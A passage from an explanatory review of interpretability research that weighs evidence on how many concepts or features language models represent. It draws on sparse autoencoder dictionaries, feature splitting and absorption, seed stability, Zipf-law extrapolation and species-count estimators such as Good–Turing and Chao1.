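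The count could also rise without any new concepts. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks grammatical contrasts, such as irregular past participles, through the first 2,000 steps of a training run. The representation of each contrast quickly spread over more directions. If each direction were counted as a concept, the total would rise even though the list of contrasts stayed the same.

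A crosscoder's count would also depend on its dictionary size. Ge and colleagues found three latents that were active on long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries contained more such latents, although after step 2,000 almost exactly one was present at each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues call this temporal feature splitting. It was rare and mainly affected latents that were often active, but it means a count of all latents across training can include the same concept several times.

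A dictionary of fixed size also can't record unlimited growth in the number of features. On a simple reading, the quantization model predicts that a model would have learned only about 1 percent of its final number of units by step 1,000. The many features that form around then don't necessarily contradict this prediction. A dictionary with 98,304 latents would mostly contain common features, which a model should learn early, and it could miss a large number of rare features learned later.

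The two Pythia models don't provide a fair comparison of model sizes because the crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents, or 128 per dimension, while the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768, or 8 per dimension.

### When a concept counts as learned

Counting concepts at a checkpoint also requires a rule for when a concept has been learned, and different rules can place the same concept at different training steps. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) looks for 35 categories of words in the matrix that turns a model's final activations into predictions. It counts a category as present once a probe can identify it with modest accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. In Pythia-160M, the 35 categories appeared between steps 128 and 1,000, with 19 of them at step 256. Most middle-layer features began to form later. In Pythia-1B, the same categories appeared between steps 128 and 2,000, so the larger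 model did not learn them in fewer steps.

A concept may still be changing after a probe can detect it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They measured how sensitive the model's loss was to the directions representing each concept. This sensitivity generally first peaked at or before the point where probe accuracy rose fastest. For some concepts, it stayed high or rose again later in training, while probe accuracy usually kept increasing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may need to keep reinforcing such concepts or learn them in several episodes.

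### Teaching a trained model new concepts

Developers often continue training a finished model on new text, a process called continual pretraining. This could add concepts but also weaken existing ones. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects with four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

In one study, researchers gave invented names to 500 concrete concepts, such as *dog*, and 500 abstract ones, such as *love*. They then trained models on facts about the concepts using these names, so that a model might learn what a dog can do without seeing the word "dog". For each concept, they identified the circuit, the part of the model's network of connections that produces most of its correct answers about that concept. In GPT-2 Large, the circuits became denser during the first one and a half passes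 through the data and stabilised after about the fifth.

Yao and colleagues then trained the models on invented biographies and measured how much they forgot. Models tended to forget the most about the concepts they had learned most strongly. Similar concepts interfered with each other during learning. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 alongside the 100 least similar. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 0.78 and 0.89.

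More training therefore doesn't guarantee more concepts, since new material can weaken what a model learned earlier. It is less clear whether the invented names gave the models new concepts, because a model that learns the properties of a dog under another name may just be connecting that name to features it already had.

### The order in which skills appear

If models learn in a consistent order, a larger model might have a smaller model's concepts plus others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order in skills. They ran 91 simple tests on nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tests covered single operations, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

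A skill counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80 percent. Models learned copying first, then simple operations on strings of letters and extracting facts from a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and then multi-step arithmetic. They usually learned combined tasks after the parts. The rank correlation between two models' orderings ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The paper gives this average for 45 pairs of models, although nine models form only 36 pairs.

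The agreement is impressive because the models came from four families and had learned from different mixtures of text. But the order was consistent only with fixed thresholds, not when each threshold was a fraction of the model's own best score on the task, so the fixed-threshold order may partly reflect how hard the tests are. Tasks that a model never learned were also tied for last in its ordering, which would increase the agreement between two models that failed the same hard tasks.

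The order in which models learn skills also can't be converted into a number of concepts, because a model that has learned to form "running" and to write in capitals may need no further concept to produce "RUNNING".

### Does frequency determine what a model learns?

Research on facts gives some support to the quantization model's assumption that models learn the most frequently used units first. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses counts of single words, word pairs and triplets in the training text to predict when Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters will learn a fact. On new facts, the predictions explained about 78 percent of the variation in how strongly the models favoured the right answer during training.

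The predicted learning times were less impressive. Their errors were between 0.77 and 0.96 on a logarithmic time scale. Assuming that every fact is learned at the same time gave errors of 1.04, 2.20 and 0.98 for the three models, so the word counts helped a lot for one model but only modestly, at best, for the other two.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found no such relationship for concepts used to judge writing and other work. The study tested 14 finished models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters. In each test, one model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the labelled texts and tried to write the instruction that had produced the labels. The first model then applied both the original and the reconstructed instruction to new texts, and the agreement between the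 two sets of labels showed how well it had conveyed the concept to the second model.

Spangher and colleagues fitted a curve for each of 1,270 concepts to show how this agreement rose with the models' general capability. They defined a concept's onset as the capability level at which its curve rose. Onset was uncorrelated with how often the words in the concept's name occur in a large collection of training text. Models acquired some concepts late even though their names consist of common words, including "active voice" and "provide context".

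This is good evidence against using the frequency of a name to predict when models acquire a concept, but much weaker evidence against the quantization model. That model depends on how often a concept helps to predict the next token, which can be very different from how often people name it. For example, most English sentences are in the active voice, but few contain the words "active voice". The onsets also come from comparing finished models that differ in size, design and training data, so they don't show when in training any one model acquired a concept.

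The same experiment offers some behavioural evidence that more capable models can work with more concepts. Agreement was still rising at the highest capability level tested for 884 of the 1,270 concepts, had already reached the target level for 321, and had levelled off below it for the other 65, many of which depended on social groups and identity. But a model may represent a concept internally without being able to put it into an instruction, so these figures aren't counts of features.

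### A more direct comparison

None of these studies applies the same dictionary method to models that vary separately in size and amount of training data. In such an experiment, researchers would train dictionaries of several sizes on each model, at the same relative depth and on the same text. They would also need to vary k, because a fixed value could put larger models at a disadvantage.

The Pythia models would be convenient to start with, since they share their training data and have many published checkpoints. But early checkpoints are an imperfect substitute for models fully trained on less data, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Untrained copies of each model would be a useful control. If a wider untrained network also needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error, researchers could estimate how much of the difference between trained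 models comes from width alone.

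## Tests against known concepts, and estimates of the total

Some categories, such as the boroughs of London or the chemical elements, have a fixed list of members. If a model can name all the members, researchers can check how many have a latent in a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, and their results are the most direct evidence of how much the largest dictionary for that model leaves out.

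### Looking for named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

The test starts with a short prompt that names a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". Templeton and colleagues took the five latents that were most active on the last token and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass.

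Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, and it can name dozens of streets in many of them. But even the dictionary with 34 million latents had a latent for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs, which left about 13 without one. Failing to find a latent for a borough therefore doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of it.

The test may have overlooked latents for some of the missing boroughs. It would miss a latent that ranked sixth or was active earlier in the name. It could also miss a latent that tracks the borough but has a vague description. The model may represent other boroughs mainly in layers that the dictionary doesn't cover.

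The model may also have no separate feature for some boroughs and identify them by combining other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A model could likewise identify Croydon by combining features for London, outer suburbs and trams. The autoencoder's copy of the activations would then contain the information about Croydon, even though no single latent stood for it. Counting every such combination as a concept would make the total almost limitless.

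### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues repeated the test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names with few other meanings, ranging from very common to very rare, and measured how often each name appears in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a latent, while those that rarely or never appeared did not.

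The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar in all four categories. In each of the three dictionaries, it was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents. When Templeton and colleagues expressed frequencies as multiples of 1/N, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

The largest dictionary has about 12 million alive latents, so its threshold is a little below one appearance in 12 million tokens. Twelve million tokens is about 9 million words, or 90 novels of 100,000 words each. For the smallest dictionary, with about a million alive latents, the threshold is near one appearance in a million tokens. A fruit whose name appears once in three million tokens would probably have a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the smallest.

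Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that, if the rule continues to hold, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. This goes far beyond their three dictionaries, which cover a 12-fold range in the number of alive latents. A billion is 85 times as many as the largest has.

The amount of training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents, if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature. At 1,000 examples per feature, learning concepts that appear once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens.

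The threshold is approximate because Templeton and colleagues measured frequency by searching for each name with a space on either side. The count for the metal lead therefore includes sentences about who will lead a team. The search also misses names followed by a comma and passages that describe a thing without naming it. If it found only half of the real mentions, the true threshold would be twice as high.

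It is also unclear whether a latent is missing because the autoencoder saw too few examples of the concept or because the model represented the concept only faintly. The autoencoders' training text resembled Claude's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training another autoencoder on text that mentions the rare elements a hundred times as often. If the missing latents then appeared, the model must already have represented those elements.

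The four categories contain only names for concrete things, which makes them easy to search for. The same threshold may not apply to sarcasm or to an unnamed pattern in computer code.

Even if the rule is right, a dictionary with a billion alive latents wouldn't necessarily contain a billion concepts, because larger dictionaries divide common concepts more finely as well as adding new ones. The two larger dictionaries for Claude have a group of latents about earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found nothing similar in the corresponding part of the smallest. But the smallest also has one latent for San Francisco, while the next has two and the largest has eleven. The dictionary size that the rule gives for reaching a rare concept includes these finer versions of common ones.

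### Extrapolating with Zipf's law

To estimate how many concepts are more common than a given threshold, one needs to know how their frequencies fall with rank. Suppose the nth most common concept appears on a fraction cn^−s of tokens, where c is the frequency of the most common one and s is the exponent. The number of concepts with a frequency of at least f is then

n = (c/f)^(1/s)

Lowering the threshold tenfold multiplies this number by 10^(1/s). In the plain form of Zipf's law, s = 1 and the number grows tenfold. At s = 1.2 it grows only 6.8-fold, because frequency falls faster with rank.

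The difference builds up quickly. The following table assumes that the most common concept appears on one token in ten:

| Rarest concept included | Concepts if s = 1 | Concepts if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 million tokens | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 15 billion | 1.5 billion | 44 million |
| 1 in 1.5 trillion | 150 billion | 2.1 billion |

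The first row corresponds to the threshold for Claude's largest dictionary. On these assumptions, its 12 million alive latents would cover only 1.2 million concepts at s = 1, or ten latents per concept. That isn't implausible, given the eleven latents for San Francisco, but the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of the most common concept.

The formula has no upper limit, so the total depends on how rare a concept can be and still be counted. One natural cutoff is the rarest concept that a model could have learned from its training data. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and needs 1,000 examples of a concept, the cutoff is one appearance in 15 billion tokens. If ten examples are enough, it is one in 1.5 trillion tokens. The last two rows of the table use these cutoffs and give estimates from 44 million to 150 billion concepts.

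Storage capacity rules out the top of this range for a small model. Morris and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on that much text can store about 29 billion bits, which is about a fifth of a bit for each of 150 billion concepts. Storing 1.5 billion concepts is at least conceivable, since each would have about 19 bits.

There is little evidence that features follow Zipf's law. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes autoencoders that limit how many tokens each latent can be active on. Autoencoders whose limits followed a Zipf distribution preserved over 10 percent more of the subject model's performance than those with equal limits. This is decent evidence that some features are much more common than others, but it doesn't establish the exponent.

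Other researchers have assumed an exponent. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) uses 1.1 for its artificial features and cites Zipf's law for words as the reason. Templeton and colleagues mention the law only as a speculative explanation for their threshold. Michaud and colleagues' measurements are consistent with exponents from 1.04 to 1.44, but they measured quanta, not concepts.

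### Agreement between dictionaries

A different approach is to look for the dictionary size at which separately trained dictionaries agree. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried this in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI company Conjecture. They reasoned that dictionaries that have found the true features should match, while incorrect ones can differ in many ways.

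To measure agreement, they took each latent in the smaller dictionary and found the most similar latent in the larger one. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between the two directions. They then averaged these best matches over the J latents of the smaller dictionary:

agreement = (1/J) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(aⱼ, bᵢ)

For example, if a dictionary had three latents with best matches of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the agreement would be 0.79.

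A dictionary that is too small should score badly because some of its latents would blend features that tend to occur together. If both dictionaries are too large, nothing would make their spare latents match. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has as many latents as there are features.

Sharkey and colleagues first tested this on artificial activations with 256 dimensions, built from 512 known features. About five features were active at a time. Some were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. Autoencoders with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered almost all of the features, and agreement was a usable guide to the right size.

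Two other signs worked on the artificial data. Latents almost never died unless the dictionary was larger than the number of features or the sparsity penalty was too strong. When the dictionary was large enough, the reconstruction error hardly changed over a range of penalties.

The three signs disagreed when Sharkey and colleagues applied them to a real language model with six layers, 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, which suggested more than 100,000 features. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 latents and was fairly flat around 32,000, without a clear optimum. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different latents, so agreement between them stayed low.

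They presented 100,000 as a lower bound supported by "very weak, tentative evidence". One of them later regretted publishing the figure because many readers had made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

Even a reliable figure for this small model wouldn't settle the number for a large one. The figure would amount to about 390 features per dimension, so if the number of features grows in proportion to width, a model with 8,192 dimensions would have 3.2 million per layer. If it grows with the square of the width, as some researchers argue, the model would have about 100 million per layer.

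Later results also undermine the use of dead latents as a sign that a dictionary has more latents than there are features to find. About 2 percent of the latents in Claude's smallest dictionary were dead, which by this reasoning would mean that a million latents were more than enough. Yet the largest dictionary had nearly 12 million live latents, so latents evidently die for reasons other than a shortage of features.

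Agreement can also mislead. In the artificial data, it seems to have been highest for a dictionary with only half as many latents as there were features. This would make sense if a small dictionary learns the most common features one by one, since a larger dictionary would also contain them. High agreement would then show that the latents are real features, but not that the list is complete.

*(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023) compares two separately trained dictionaries for an MLP layer of Pythia-70M to identify individual latents on which they agree. More than 600 matched closely. The author expected between 8,000 and 16,000 to be learnable but gave no calculation.

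Most of the unmatched latents in that experiment were dead. But after training other dictionaries on more text, the author found more unmatched latents that seemed meaningful, so a count of matches can leave out real features. There may also be no single complete list of features to find, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues.

### Estimating unseen species

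Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have seen only some of them. One simple way to estimate the total is to survey the forest twice, multiply the numbers of species found in the two surveys, and divide by the number found in both. For two dictionaries with 1,000 real features each and 600 in common, the estimate would be about 1,700 features.

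This assumes that every species is equally easy to find and that the surveys are independent. Dictionaries violate both assumptions because they all tend to learn the common features first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Feature splitting pushes the estimate up, because two dictionaries that divide a concept differently would seem to have found different things.

Other methods need only one survey and use the number of species that appear in it once or twice. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the idea to Fisher, Corbet and Williams, who used it on animal populations in 1943. Efron and Thisted later treated words as species and Shakespeare's works as the sample to estimate how many words he knew but never used. They estimated his total vocabulary at 66,534 words, according to *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025).

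The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new species. If a sample has n observations and f₁ species appear in it exactly once, this chance is about

f₁/n

A species seen only once was new when it was observed, so the share of such observations indicates how often new species are still appearing. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) presents a version of this estimate that works for any number of species, even infinitely many, with any frequencies.

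Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of unseen species. If f₂ species appear exactly twice, the number that don't appear at all is at least about

f₁²/(2f₂)

To see why, suppose species i is expected to appear λᵢ times. Its chances of appearing zero times, once and twice are e^−λᵢ, λᵢe^−λᵢ and λᵢ²e^−λᵢ/2. Summing each over all species gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, where f₀ is the number of unseen species. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that, for these expected values, f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂. The two sides are equal if all species are equally common, and the true number can exceed the estimate by more when their frequencies differ more.

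Suppose researchers could identify the main concept on each of 10,000 tokens, and found 1,200 different concepts, of which 600 appeared once and 150 appeared twice. Good–Turing gives a 6 percent chance that the next token's main concept will be new. Chao1 gives 600²/(2 × 150) = 1,200 unseen concepts, for a total of at least 2,400.

The true total could still be over a billion. If a billion equally rare concepts shared 5 percent of all tokens, about 500 of them would appear in the sample, almost certainly once each. Another 669 concepts, each expected to appear three times, would add about 100 that appear once and 150 that appear twice. If 64 very common concepts filled the remaining tokens, the sample would again contain about 1,200 concepts, including 600 that appear once and 150 that appear twice.

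The Good–Turing estimate would still be right in this case, because the chance of a new concept is about 6 percent. But no formula based on these counts could distinguish a total of 2,400 from a total of a billion. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of ordinary text a list covers far more reliably than how many entries are missing from it.

Mistakes in identifying concepts would add further error. If 200 of the 600 concepts that appeared once were duplicates of others on the list, the Chao1 estimate of unseen concepts would fall from 1,200 to about 530. Word counts pose a related problem, because so many words appear only once. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) tested estimators on Shakespeare and a large collection of word counts from Google, and found that those relying heavily on such words became less stable as they predicted further ahead.

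A real token also has several features at once, unlike an animal, which belongs to one species. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) covers this case. The formula is still f₁/n, but it gives the expected number of new features in the next token, which can be more than 1. If 20,000 features each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tokens, the next token should have about two new ones.

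### Counting what a model can name

No published study seems to have applied Good–Turing or Chao1 to a language model's internal features. In the closest study, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used the answers of nine models to estimate how many mathematical theorems they could name. The researchers asked each model for 20 theorems 30,000 times, checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then counted how many theorems appeared once, twice and so on.

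From these counts, they predicted how many new theorems would appear in t times as many further prompts. The basic formula for this is

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

The estimator becomes very unstable when t is above 1. At t = 100, it multiplies the number of theorems seen twice by −10,000. Li and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version, which shrinks such large weights and ignores theorems seen more than about eight times.

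The smoothed estimates closely matched the true number of new theorems when Li and colleagues used part of the answers to predict the rest. However, those tests covered only values of t up to 3, while the published totals use t = 100. The table gives some of these totals:

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
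| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80. But the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data, so the plateau is not evidence that a model has run out of theorems. With the setting that worked best for most models, the weight on theorems seen once is 7.6 at t = 80 and 7.7 at t = 100, and it cannot exceed 8. The other weights also approach fixed limits.

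The totals are also hard to believe as measures of knowledge. It is very unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has learned only 201 theorems, or that a model with 3 billion parameters has learned more than six times as many. The method measures how varied a model's answers to one prompt are, and the totals changed when Li and colleagues reworded the prompt or altered the sampling settings.

Features would be even harder to count this way, because no outside reference can show whether two latents represent the same feature, whereas a Wikipedia page can show whether two names refer to the same theorem. Researchers could apply Good–Turing to a single dictionary by counting the latents that are active once or twice in a sample of text, but this would only estimate how many apparently dead latents would become active in a larger sample. It would not estimate how many features have no latent. For that,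 researchers would need many dictionaries trained on different text and a reliable way to match their latents.

### What the companies have said

The best-known figures for the total are guesses. OpenAI's figure of "billions or trillions of features" is a guess at how large an autoencoder may need to be, not at how many concepts GPT-4 has.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that their list of concepts for Claude 3 Sonnet was "orders of magnitude short" of complete, but they didn't estimate the total. They also didn't know how they would recognise a complete list, and weren't sure that aiming for one was the right way to think about the problem.

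If "orders of magnitude" means a factor of 100 to 1,000, Claude would have about 1 billion to 12 billion features. This range overlaps with the lower part of OpenAI's, but the overlap is weak support for either guess because both companies used similar autoencoders and saw similar signs that their dictionaries were incomplete.

The upper part of OpenAI's range is hard to reconcile with what models can store. If each concept took 12 bits to store and each parameter held 2, a trillion concepts would need 6 trillion parameters. A dictionary might still need a trillion latents to describe a smaller model, because latents can also stand for combinations and minor variants that the model doesn't store separately.

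## Replication tests: do the same features come back

A layer has a total number of features only if its set of features is fixed. If it is, dictionaries trained on that layer should mostly contain the same features, even when researchers change the dictionary size, the training text or the random numbers that training starts from. Many latents fail this test. In 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed a theory in which a fixed set exists despite these failures, and their tests had more encouraging results.

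### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow latents in place of a single broad one, such as the eleven for San Francisco that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude's largest dictionary. In the one-layer model of 2023, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found one latent for days of the week in a 768-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small, and separate latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152. The direction of the broad latent was close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

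This is compatible with a fixed set of features. GPT-2 may represent the seven days separately, and 768 latents may be too few to distinguish them. But even then, it isn't obvious whether to count one concept, seven, or eight (the seven days plus the general idea of a weekday).

A dictionary can also split features that the model doesn't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues imagine a network with three features for colours and three for shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each feature, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the first dictionary would have 200 latents and the second 10,000.

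The sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents a combination of features. Suppose the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and both features have strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2α. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activations equally well with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41α. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by using spare latents for combinations, even though the network has only six features.

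### Absorption

A broad latent can also stay in the dictionary but fail to activate on some tokens it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A narrower latent for "short" is active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the narrow latent has taken over part of the broad feature.

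The sparsity penalty causes this too. The feature "starts with S" is present whenever the token is "short", so a single latent can point along the sum of the two features' directions while the broad "starts with S" latent stays off. This reduces the penalty as much as the blue-square latent does, and it needs no extra latent because "short" never occurs without its S.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features in perpendicular directions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. The researchers then made one feature, present on 5 percent of inputs, appear only alongside another, present on 25 percent. The latent for the more common feature switched off whenever both were present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing that feature. The direction of the rarer feature's latent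 became the sum of the two features' directions.

The evidence from Gemma is also convincing. The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent does. But it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes roughly the same amount of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

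Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably understates how common it is, because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes their place.

Absorption is a bigger problem for using the list than for its length. The entry "starts with S" is in the dictionary, and its most active examples all fit the description, but the concept can be present when the latent is inactive. A reader of the list would have no reason to suspect that "short" is an exception. Costa and Tolooshams cite work by Dorrell (2026) that explains both splitting and absorption from the conditions an optimal dictionary must satisfy.

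### Completeness and indivisibility

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They mostly used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small.

If a latent from a larger dictionary contains information that a smaller dictionary lacks, adding the latent to the smaller dictionary should reduce the reconstruction error. If the smaller dictionary already covers that information, adding the latent counts it twice and should increase the error. Bussmann and Leask found that the similarity between latents' directions predicts fairly well whether the error rises or falls. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was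 at most 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. When latents were added one at a time, 628 of the novel ones reduced the error, and 598 of the other 879 increased it. Adding all the novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10 percent. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Bussmann and Leask's summary puts the share of novel latents at about 35 percent, but the share for this pair was 43 percent.

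They then built a combined dictionary by starting with the smallest and adding the novel latents from each larger one in turn. It had 40,214 latents and a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304, partly because more of its latents were active on each token. The seven dictionaries below the largest have about 97,500 latents in total, so removing near-duplicates left roughly 41 percent. Adding up the latents in dictionaries of different sizes would therefore give a count that is much too high.

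Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but it can't show whether a sufficiently large dictionary would be complete. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary, as if each direction were a set of activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own and described each direction with about four of them.

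The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the latent for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check such descriptions across more latents, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It was correct 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

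This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries overlap with broader ones in an orderly way, but weaker evidence that the narrow latents are only combinations of the broader ones. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model could still have a feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those of related features.

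The total depends heavily on whether one counts parts or combinations of parts. 2,304 parts can form more than a trillion combinations of four. Leask and colleagues conclude that the best dictionary size depends on the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models and no dictionaries on the scale of those built for Claude.

### Different random seeds

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

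Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, the dictionaries shared only 42 percent of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

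A dictionary may lack some latents only because it had no room for them. If so, pooling more runs should eventually produce a complete list. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, and on average about 35 percent of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. About 103,000 latents were therefore found only once, and at least 21,000 recurred. The pooled list would have at least 124,000 entries, nearly four times as many as any single dictionary.

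The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. If the share does level off above zero, every new run adds latents that no earlier run found, and the pooled list never ends. Nine runs are too few to be confident that it does level off.

The unmatched latents were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So a latent with a clear meaning may still depend on the seed.

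Earlier results showed more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, previous studies of GPT-2 found more than 90 percent of latents in common. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty, both of which increase agreement. More training also increases agreement, and allowing more active latents per token reduces it.

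The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope. Latents in different Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore be similar partly because the dictionaries had a common starting point.

### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on a middle layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, and the dictionaries differed only in their initial weights. For every latent, they measured the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. The share averaged about 75 percent, but it varied widely. Most latents came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

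They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. The shares depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Type of autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
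| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The standard autoencoder was the most consistent but reconstructed the activations least accurately. JumpReLU reconstructed them as well as the best TopK dictionary, with about a third as many unstable latents. Some of the instability must therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model under study.

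Unstable latents contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable latents and groups of unstable latents four times as large, because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Among descriptions of unstable latents, 39 percent mentioned a substring, such as a fragment of a word, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

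With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

Although the individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of activation space, so they aren't just noise. This could happen if, for example, twenty features all had directions in a single plane. Many different sets of directions can cover that plane about equally well, and an autoencoder may learn any of them. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. Latents for the ordinary features nearly always came back, while those for the planar features came back about a quarter of the time.

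In such a region, the activations may not determine the number of features, even if they determine the number of dimensions. As Gerasimov and colleagues note, the result doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has this cause.

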